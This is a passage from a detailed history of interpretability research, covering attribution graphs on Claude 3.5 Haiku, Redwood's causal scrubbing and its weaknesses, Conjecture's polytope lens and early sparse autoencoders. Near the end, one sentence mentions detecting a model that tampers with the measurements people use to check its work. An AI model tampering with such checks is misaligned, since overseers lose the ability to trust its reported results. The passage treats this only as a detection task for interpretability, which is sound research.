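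$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features at that layer and all earlier ones then combine to approximate the MLP's output:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k$$

Because one feature can write to many layers, the resulting circuits need fewer steps. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

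A replacement model does not behave exactly like the original. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same top prediction as the original for 50% of test prompts, excluding those where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference and fix the attention weights at their original values. This forces the outputs to match exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

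With the attention weights fixed, features affect one another linearly. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of the connection. An attribution graph shows these influences from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

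Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed that it reached this answer in two ways. In one, it worked out the state first. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The other was a memorised association that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

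Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The last experiment is especially convincing because the explanation predicted a specific new answer that damaging the model alone would be unlikely to produce.

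The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say even these reveal only a small fraction of what the model does.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show that a head carried "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". This omission matters particularly for the sentence about Mary and John because that choice, which the S-inhibition heads cause, is the central step in Redwood's explanation. Redwood did not explain the MLPs, which are the components that Anthropic's features replace.

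Large laboratories did adopt the practice of tracing a specific behaviour through a model's components, and applied it to models that outsiders could not open. The aim of explaining that behaviour from end to end has held up less well. Google DeepMind's team explained only how Chinchilla selects a letter, and an attribution graph covers a single prompt, whereas Redwood had tried to account for a whole class of sentences. Redwood had also tested whether its circuit was enough to produce the behaviour by ablating every head outside it. Anthropic's experiments on Haiku were a less demanding test, showing that the features in a graph affect the answer as predicted but not that they are enough to produce it.

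## Causal scrubbing as a test of explanations

Redwood's interpretability team had to devise its own tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality for its indirect-object circuit. Other teams also chose their own evidence. Researchers who had located facts in GPT-2 replaced the activations of the neurons they had identified, and the model then behaved as if the edited fact were true. Anthropic offered six lines of evidence about induction heads. A reader needed expert knowledge of two such explanations to compare their quality.

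In 2022 Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a single procedure for testing almost any explanation of this kind. Redwood hoped that larger teams, and eventually programs, could then propose explanations without an expert judging each one. It also saw a use for the procedure in relaxed adversarial training, which needs a mechanical way to evaluate arguments that a model's internals will make it misbehave. But the field did not settle on a standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) reports that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations.

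### Writing an explanation as a graph

The procedure starts with a network, a dataset and a number to explain, usually the network's average loss on that dataset. A hypothesis then has three parts:

- $G$ is the network drawn as a graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries one node's output to another. Researchers may redraw the network, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, provided that it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset.
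- $I$ is a simpler graph, the interpretation. Its nodes are usually features that a person can understand.
- $c$ is a map that pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$ and preserves the arrows.

Any node of $G$ without a partner in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis.

Redwood illustrated this with a small network that reads three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Its activations A, B and C feed into a final activation D. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether $z_1 > 3$, B represents whether $z_2 > 3$, D represents whether at least one of these is true, and C and $z_3$ are unimportant.

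The map only groups the inputs and does not specify which activation value of A means "yes". The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so if the hypothesis is right, replacing A's activation on one with its activation on the other will not harm the network's performance.

### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits:

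1. Draw a random reference input from the dataset and keep its label for scoring.
2. Start at the network's output and look at the nodes that feed into it. For each node that has a partner in the interpretation, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on that partner's feature.
3. Treat the new input as the reference for that node and repeat step 2 on the nodes that feed into it, continuing back to the network's inputs.
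4. For nodes without a partner, use their activations on a random input. Unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork of activations, and measure the loss against the original label.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

With (5, 6, 7) as the reference, A might receive its first number from (8, 0, 4) and its other two from an unrelated input. B might receive its second number from (1, 9, 2), and C might run on another unrelated input. The network should still output "yes".

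Redwood swapped in activations from other inputs because it thought that zeros and averages can put the network in an abnormal state and remove variation that later components may respond to. It gave the example of a network trained with dropout, in which one module takes over whenever another is switched off. Setting the main module to zero triggers the backup, so the main module looks useless. Giving it an activation from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls. Swapping in activations this way might prevent the self-repair that had hidden the importance of the name movers in GPT-2 small, at least where the backup responds to a missing signal rather than a wrong one.

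Redwood reported its results as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unaltered network, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps. $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss after shuffling the labels, so that outputs and correct answers are unrelated. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0, the hypothesis recovers $(3.0 - 2.3)/(3.0 - 2.0) = 70\%$ of the loss. The score can exceed 100% if the swaps lower the loss below $L_{\text{model}}$, and can fall below zero if they raise it above $L_{\text{random}}$.

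### A false hypothesis and a vague one

Suppose each number in the small example is above 3 half the time, independently of the others, and the network is always right. The correct answer is then "yes" for three-quarters of inputs. For simplicity, let the loss be the error rate, so the network's loss is zero. With shuffled labels, the network's output and the label disagree $2 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac14 = 37.5\%$ of the time.

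A false hypothesis would be that the network uses only the first number and that B is unimportant. When $z_1$ is above 3, A still produces a "yes" after the swaps, so the network's answer is right. When $z_1$ is 3 or below, the answer depends on B, which now comes from a random input and is wrong half the time. The error rate is 25%, so the hypothesis recovers only $(37.5 - 25)/37.5$, or a third, of the loss, which shows that it is false.

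A vaguer hypothesis scores much higher. Suppose a researcher proposes only that the network as a whole computes whether $z_1$ or $z_2$ is above 3, and leaves out A, B, C and D. The procedure can then only swap the final output for the output on another input with the same answer. This never causes an error, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. The hypothesis is true, but it would score just as well on a network that had memorised a table of answers. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis is specific enough to permit swaps that could have caused errors.

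Correlated features cause a related problem. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ were equal throughout the dataset, a researcher could mislabel A as a detector for $z_3 > 3$ and still recover 100%, as long as the hypothesis did not specify which of the numbers A reads.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a tiny transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and never closes one before opening it. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. The transformer has three layers with two heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

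Redwood had already studied this network by hand. It believed that head 0.0 measures the share of opening parentheses between each position and the end of the string. It also believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use this share to check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that head 2.1 uses it to check the nesting depth at every position. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the full results.

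| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Basic: two heads check the totals and one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Improved: the first two also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Improved, with details of how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
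| Improved, with details of how the third head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Improved, with both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because each added detail permitted more swaps. The final version combined activations from up to 51 different strings in a single run. Its loss of 1.22 almost exactly equals the sum of the losses from adding each set of details alone, so the errors in the two halves of the explanation seem to have been largely separate.

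These percentages are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues noted that they would not have realized from the basic hypothesis's 88% alone that a check was missing. In another experiment, they gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 on a random string, which removed the information those heads supposedly depend on. The score fell only from 88% to 84%.

The zero point also inflates the explanation's score. Shuffled labels produce a very high loss because the network is nearly always confident, and confident mistakes are heavily penalized. A classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of balance, matching the share of strings that are balanced, would have a loss of 0.573. Redwood's formula would give it a score of 87%, well above the final hypothesis. Redwood's researchers conceded that they should have included this comparison, but replied that the scrubbed network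 is also very confident, so its high loss does not mean that its answers are uninformative. The accuracy figures partly support them. The final hypothesis leaves the network 82% accurate, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

### Induction in a small language model

The second application tested an explanation that other researchers already accepted. Redwood studied two induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", these heads help the model predict "ley".

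In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer records at the first "ley" that "urs" came just before it, and an induction head at the second "urs" finds that record and copies "ley". This implies that the induction head's query (what it looks for) and value (what it copies) come directly from the tokens, while its key (what it matches against) comes from the previous-token head.

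Redwood tested these claims on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. Redwood scored each test by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered, with 0% meaning that the induction heads contributed nothing useful. Scrubbing according to one claim at a time recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. Scrubbing according to all three, which together form the standard account, recovered only 35%.

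The team then revised the account in steps.

| Account of the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Include the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current or previous token | 62% |
| Let the heads match on the last three tokens instead of one | 76% |
| Also leave the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% |
| Scrub those four again, but model the other three as attending only to the current token | 86% |
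| Also allow for unusual behaviour of the previous-token head, for example after quotation marks | 89% |

The three other heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. If the current word is "Democratic", one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. Since every copy has the same token vector, attending to all of them has much the same effect as attending to the current one. That simplification let the team replace a hypothesis that permitted few swaps with a more specific one, though the result was five percentage points worse.

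*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that Redwood described the first experiment to some of the researchers who had written about induction heads and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so the low score was consistent with what these specialists already believed. The score measured how much the textbook description left out. It also guided the revisions, which is probably the best evidence that the method is useful. Redwood thought that reaching such a precise account with ad hoc checks would have been much harder.

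### A second look at the indirect-object circuit

Variengien, who helped discover the indirect-object circuit, later scrubbed GPT-2 small according to the team's diagram. He left the MLPs intact, as the original study had, and ran every path outside the diagram on a sentence with different names. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50% of normal, compared with 87% in the team's faithfulness test. When he also restricted the paths through the MLPs, the difference fell to 22% of normal.

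The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment. He used 100 sentences, so the average is accurate to about six points either way. He suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in the network.

Variengien gave two reasons for the drop. Replacing activations with those from another sentence does more damage than replacing them with averages, and causal scrubbing preserves only particular paths, whereas the faithfulness test preserved whole heads. Later experiments by Miller and colleagues support the first reason more than the second. Inserting activations from a single sentence lowered the circuit's score, but cutting the connections between heads raised it. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. In his view,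 the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but many other paths also matter, and nobody can describe them concisely.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing cannot prove a hypothesis. Redwood borrowed an idea from ARC's work on heuristic explanations and compared the method to an argument that further evidence can overturn. The team suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation of a network.

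One weakness is that errors can cancel out. Suppose an induction head raises the logit of the right answer by 10, a second head lowers it by 3, and the rest of the network raises it by 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head accounts for the net increase of 10, even though it omits two mechanisms. This had already happened with the indirect-object circuit, where leaving out the negative name movers helped the 13-head version match the full model's score.

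Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for failures of the method in artificial graphs whose true workings they knew. Causal scrubbing identified correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong an incorrect one was. But some incorrect hypotheses recovered the full loss because the swaps improved the output on some inputs and harmed it on others. Comparing losses input by input, instead of only on average, can reveal this cancellation.

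A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. Chan and colleagues describe a game in which a model must guess the last bit of a number's cryptographic hash, with a 50% chance of being right. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also say "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and say "I don't know" in hard ones. If easy and hard rounds are equally common, this strategy averages 0.25 points a round.

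Suppose the hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the correct answer in hard ones. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each input with another that should produce the same answer under the hypothesis. For a hard round whose correct answer is 1, half the replacements are other hard rounds, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy rounds on which the model guesses 1, which earns 10 points. The average in hard rounds therefore rises from 0 to 5. In easy rounds it falls to 0.25, because half of the model's guesses turn into "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, ten times its real score. The gain comes from using the correct answers to choose the replacements, as the hypothesis requires, but it is counted in the model's score.

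As a defence, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add true details to a hypothesis. A sound explanation should keep its score whatever the adversary adds. In the game, the adversary would add the fact that the model behaves differently in easy and hard rounds. The procedure could then no longer swap easy rounds with hard ones, and the average would return to 0.25.

### Dependence on the graph and the scale

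Researchers can redraw the network's graph in many equivalent ways, and the choice affects the score. Suppose a network's output includes random noise, and a researcher splits the noise term into two equal halves and calls both unimportant. Causal scrubbing may then take the halves from different inputs. The sum of two independent halves has only half the variance of the original noise, so splitting the term makes the scrubbed network look more accurate.

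Similarly, in the parenthesis experiments, splitting head 2.1's input at each position into separately sampled parts raised the score from 77% to 84%, although it made the hypothesis more specific. Strings occasionally carry a signal of imbalance that the hypothesis omits, and taking the parts from different strings diluted it. Chan and colleagues judged the improvement illegitimate. An adversary could have prevented it by requiring the parts to come from the same string, but the team did not know what to do when an adversary wants to redraw the graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it.

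Critics also worried that the method cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that compute the same function. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* qualifies this with the example of two sorting algorithms, quicksort and merge sort. The one-step hypothesis "sort the list" cannot distinguish them, but a hypothesis that divides quicksort into several steps would fail on a network that uses merge sort, because the intermediate results would not match.

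The dataset restricts causal scrubbing in two further ways. The method can only swap inputs that agree exactly on a feature, so it is poorly suited to continuous quantities, for which close values ought to be interchangeable. It also needs the dataset to contain such matching inputs. Redwood gave the example of a text with a particular first name at its 12th, 45th and 317th tokens and a particular surname at its 13th, 46th and 234th. No other text on the web is likely to match it.

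The choice of zero point can change a percentage greatly. In the induction experiment, 0% meant losing only what the two induction heads contributed. If the zero point had instead been the loss with shuffled labels, and that loss were 2, removing the induction heads' useful contribution entirely would have scored 97%, and every account in the table would have looked nearly perfect. The 35% for induction and the 72% for parentheses are therefore not comparable.

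A few months after publication, one of the method's authors wrote that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the loss-recovered numbers. They thought existing explanations could plausibly be either good enough for alignment work or "so wrong as to be basically useless". They suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails, and using loss recovered only to guide the search for explanations.

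The method can also take a great deal of computation. It visits a node once for every path between that node and the output, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. An extreme hypothesis might treat all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as important and connect each one to every head in earlier layers. A path can skip each layer or pass through one of its twelve heads, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths. Practical hypotheses are much smaller, but writing each one as a formal graph still takes skilled work.

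### Causal abstraction and statistical tests

Geiger and others were testing explanations by swapping activations before Redwood did. They had been using causal abstraction to analyse language models since 2020, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes. In this method, researchers pair the variables of a simple causal model with parts of a network. They then change a variable and its counterpart in the same way and check whether the model and the network give the same answer.

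Given (5, 1, 7), the network that looks for a number above 3 answers "yes" because of the 5. To test the explanation with causal abstraction, a researcher replaces A's activation with the one from (2, 0, 4). In the simple model, neither of the first two numbers is now above 3, so the answer should change to "no", and the researcher checks whether the network's answer changes too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because $z_1 > 3$ is true for only one of the two inputs. It checks that swaps which should make no difference don't worsen the network's performance, whereas causal abstraction also checks that other swaps have the predicted effect. The experiment that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" also tested whether a swap had its predicted effect.

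In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present causal abstraction as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability and fit causal scrubbing, path patching and other methods into it. A shared theory makes it easier to state what each method tests, but the methods can still give different results. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three approaches and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

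A passing score also does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that many contradictory hypotheses can fit the same observations, and said that small improvements to their algorithm would not change this. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers often assume the benefits of defining a cause by what happens when they change it, but ignore the pitfalls. The backup heads in GPT-2 small illustrate one pitfall, because they hide the name movers' part in causing the answer.

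Statistical tests offer another way to judge a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses them to check six circuits from earlier research against three criteria. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the test for unnecessary parts. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the six circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

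These tests provide a standard procedure for addressing Redwood's original questions about faithfulness and minimality. They are narrower than causal scrubbing in one respect, because they check which components and connections belong in the circuit, whereas a scrubbing hypothesis can also specify what each component represents.

### Redwood leaves interpretability

When Redwood introduced causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work and was optimistic about applying it to larger models. Within months, Redwood had abandoned interpretability. In a review posted under *Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, said that its core contribution had been "to produce negative results about interpretability". Speaking only for himself, he described these results as the reason Redwood had left the field, and he was glad it had.

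Shlegeris argued that the scores were low because the explanations were poor. He believed that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he did not expect anyone to. If so, a better measure of faithfulness would have little value. He wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations".

He also thought the method had had little influence, that it was somewhat tedious to implement and made researchers' explanations look bad, and that the field put little effort into checking whether explanations were faithful. A commenter on the review agreed with much of this but listed several later uses. The commenter had scrubbed a toy network that does modular arithmetic and found that the published explanation held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles.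 Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models*, part of the documentation for an interpretability toolkit, includes causal scrubbing among the toolkit's tests.

The largest network Redwood tested causal scrubbing on was GPT-2 small. Some of the method's ideas spread further through ACDC, a circuit-finding program that one of its authors said was inspired by causal scrubbing. ACDC does not need a starting hypothesis. It also avoids the explosion in the number of paths by testing connections one at a time, but it does not explain what the connections represent.

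Shlegeris recommended that people who work with a model's internals measure success on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. Repairing the biography classifier, as Marks and colleagues did in 2025, is another such task. Their feature circuit left much of the network unexplained, but they used it to find features whose deletion made the classifier much more accurate. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it would recover little of the loss. This result fits Shlegeris's advice, but it weakens the argument that researchers should leave interpretability because its explanations are incomplete.

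## Conjecture's work from polytopes to sparse autoencoders

Redwood built its explanations out of attention heads. Conjecture started with the more basic question of which parts of a network an explanation should refer to. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps also to boats. One in GPT-2 medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Seeing that such a neuron is active does not reveal which of these things it is responding to, and ablating it disrupts the network's processing of all of them.

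Conjecture published two approaches to interpreting neural networks in 2022, polytopes and sparse autoencoders. It gave up on polytopes within months, but sparse autoencoders became one of the most widely used methods in interpretability.

### Three features in two dimensions

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

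Suppose part of a network outputs only two numbers but has to represent whether a text is French, whether it is legal and whether it is about cooking. It could use three directions, each 120 degrees from the others:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, then applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero.

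| Features present | Activation | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and legal | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the interference and the readings are perfect. With two, each reading is half what it should be. With all three, the directions cancel and the information is lost.

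The scheme is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, 99% of the texts with any feature have just one. If each is present in half of all texts, only 43% do. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks likewise represented more extra features as the features became rarer. The networks arranged them in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra, though the researchers suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their toy model.

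Both numbers in the example are polysemantic. The first rises for French and falls for legal texts and cooking, and the second rises for legal texts and falls for cooking. Someone who studied either number alone would see unrelated topics mixed together, although the three features are distinct.

### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, doubted that directions alone could explain how neural networks represent features. Scaling up an activation can change its meaning in a real network, whereas in a purely linear one it would only make the meaning stronger. When the researchers scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar caused in one layer of InceptionV1, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

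Thresholds cause this. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input passes a certain level, and then grows in proportion. Take a network with one input and two such neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

When $x$ is below 0, both neurons are off and $y = 0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and $y = x$. Above 1, both are on and $y = 2x - 1$. The thresholds divide the line into three pieces, and the network computes a different linear function on each.

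With many inputs, each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat surface, and neurons in later layers add cuts that bend where they meet earlier ones. The cuts divide the space into pieces called polytopes. Within a polytope the network is exactly linear, so directions keep their meaning as the activation grows, as long as it stays inside. A code listing which neurons are on or off identifies each polytope. In the small example, the codes are 00, 10 and 11.

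The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there are too many to study one by one. But crossing a boundary switches only one neuron on or off, so neighbouring polytopes usually treat their inputs nearly the same way. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

They tested three predictions of this view. One was that small regions of activation space would have a single meaning even where neurons and directions did not. They used a clustering program to group nearby activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, and most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Grouping the on-off codes also worked, although the codes do not record how strongly each neuron fired.

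This support is weaker than it may appear because, as Black and colleagues acknowledged, any network that treats similar inputs similarly will place them close together. Nearest-neighbour search engines depend on this. The experiment also produced evidence for the rival view. The researchers used a standard technique to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 small, which were largely monosemantic (each had a single meaning).

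The researchers also predicted that networks would place more boundaries between different kinds of things than between things of the same kind. To test this, they counted how many neurons differed between the codes for two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. It was larger in layers nearer the output and absent from an untrained network, so training had produced it.

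The remaining prediction held up less well. If boundaries mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, scaling an activation up or down should change the network's answer where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway between the original activation and zero. But when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

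### Whether directions already suffice

When Conjecture posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, one interpretability researcher objected that transformers seem badly suited to polytopes. Each layer rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before reading it, which preserves the vector's direction but can move it into another polytope. The amount of rescaling also depends on everything else the model is representing, so a feature that depended on staying inside a polytope would be fragile, and training should favour directions instead.

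The authors replied that this seemed reasonable, though they had not thought much about the rescaling step. They pointed out that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For instance, if every boundary passed through zero, the polytopes would be unbounded cones, and staying in one would amount to keeping the same direction. They also thought that an explanation would still have to include each layer's thresholds.

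The critic answered that the case for directions had never assumed a linear network. On that view, researchers interpret directions at each stage, and the network uses the thresholds between stages to turn one set of meaningful directions into another. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, but the paper had not shown that they make a network easier to understand.

Another reader asked how polytopes would help someone isolate what photographs of sunny days have in common and combine it with a photograph of a duck. With directions, one can simply add the "sunny" direction to the "duck" direction. The authors said this was one of the major questions they had to answer before polytopes could be really useful.

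Black and colleagues had already identified a problem with clustering in the paper: it puts each activation in exactly one group. A sunny photograph of a duck belongs to a "sunny duck" group with no stated connection to other ducks. They compared this to having a long list of features of which only one can be active at a time, and wrote that it would be better to allow several. They also wrote that they were not sure whether the gains of their approach were worth the extra complexity.

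In November 2022, Conjecture called the practical utility of polytopes "negligible" in *a retrospective after 8 months of work*. Its test for interpretability research was whether people could use it to do something concrete they could not do before, and polytopes had not met that test. Conjecture also thought it had spent too long polishing the polytopes paper, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment.

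Conjecture judged its other projects almost as harshly. Its most popular post, on understanding GPT-like models as simulators, had helped newcomers more than experienced researchers. Refine, an incubator meant to produce radically different research agendas, had mainly given its five participants a better grounding in the field, and Conjecture did not plan to repeat it. No other organisation had publicly adopted a policy like Conjecture's for handling dangerous information. The company resolved to run shorter experiments and publish results sooner, even if some turned out to be "stupid".

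### How a sparse autoencoder works

In its next project, Conjecture went back to treating features as directions and worked on how to split an activation into several features at once, which clustering could not do.

In the example with three features, this means using only two numbers to work out how much of each feature is present. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) points out that ordinary algebra cannot do this, because there are more unknowns than equations. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. An activation of (1, 0) could mean one unit of French, or two units of French with one unit each of legal and cooking. The problem becomes solvable if only a few features are present at a time and none in a negative amount. The simplest explanation of (1, 0) is then one unit of French.

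A sparse autoencoder searches for such explanations without knowing the directions in advance. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat x$ of the activation. In the version that EleutherAI researchers used in 2023,

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^{\top} c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

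Each row of the matrix $M$ is the direction $f_i$ of one feature, with length 1, and $b$ sets a threshold for each feature. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a chosen number $\alpha$. This sparsity penalty pushes the network to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible. There are normally more features than the activation has dimensions, and the autoencoder learns them without labels.

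Suppose training has found the three directions in the example, with thresholds of zero. For a French text, the strengths are (1, 0, 0), the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is $\alpha$. For a text that is both French and legal, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is half as long as it should be, and the loss is $0.25 + \alpha$. The autoencoder has identified the right two features but underestimated their strengths.

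### Conjecture's interim report

In December 2022, a few weeks after the retrospective, Conjecture published a rough interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its main experiment used artificial activations so that the team would know the true features. The team drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and generated each activation by combining a few of them. To make the data more realistic, it made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together.

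A sparse autoencoder recovered nearly all of the true directions. This mildly surprised the team, because an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. The choice of sparsity penalty was important, but values spanning almost a factor of ten worked. The team also did not need to know the number of true features, because the autoencoder still recovered them when its dictionary was up to eight times too large.

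The team then tried the method on a six-layer language model it had trained on Wikipedia. Nobody knew the model's true features, so the team looked for indirect signs that the autoencoder had found them. One was agreement between autoencoders of different sizes. The team reasoned that there are many wrong dictionaries but only one right one, so two dictionaries that contained the true features should match.

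Dictionaries of different sizes learned similar features on the artificial data. On the language model, their features were often quite different, and even the largest dictionary did not run out of features to find. Conjecture could not tell whether it had used too small a dictionary, trained for too short a time or made a false assumption about how language models represent features. A brief follow-up in April 2023 got results much closer to those on the artificial data, but it used a tiny model whose residual stream was only 16 numbers wide.

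Conjecture also warned in the interim report that the method might never be useful for frontier models. The model the team studied had a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and the team very tentatively estimated that it held more than 100,000 features. If that ratio applied to large models, extracting their features might take more compute than training the models had.

Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later regretted publishing the estimate, because many readers had taken it too seriously. In his review of the report, he also explained that the sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate features systematically, even when only one is present. A reader worked out a simple case. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature, whose true strength is 2, and $\alpha$ is 1. It minimises

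$$(2 - c)^2 + c$$

which is smallest at $c = 1.5$. The penalty has removed a quarter of the feature's strength.

Sharkey estimated that the report had advanced this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought its influence partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which had drawn criticism at the time.

### Features in Pythia

Sharkey moved to Apollo Research, another alignment organisation, and supervised the work that applied the method to existing language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on two of EleutherAI's open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Three of the five researchers, including Cunningham and Ewart, were at EleutherAI. A typical training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, which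 made the earlier worry about how much computation the method needed seem less serious, at least for small models.

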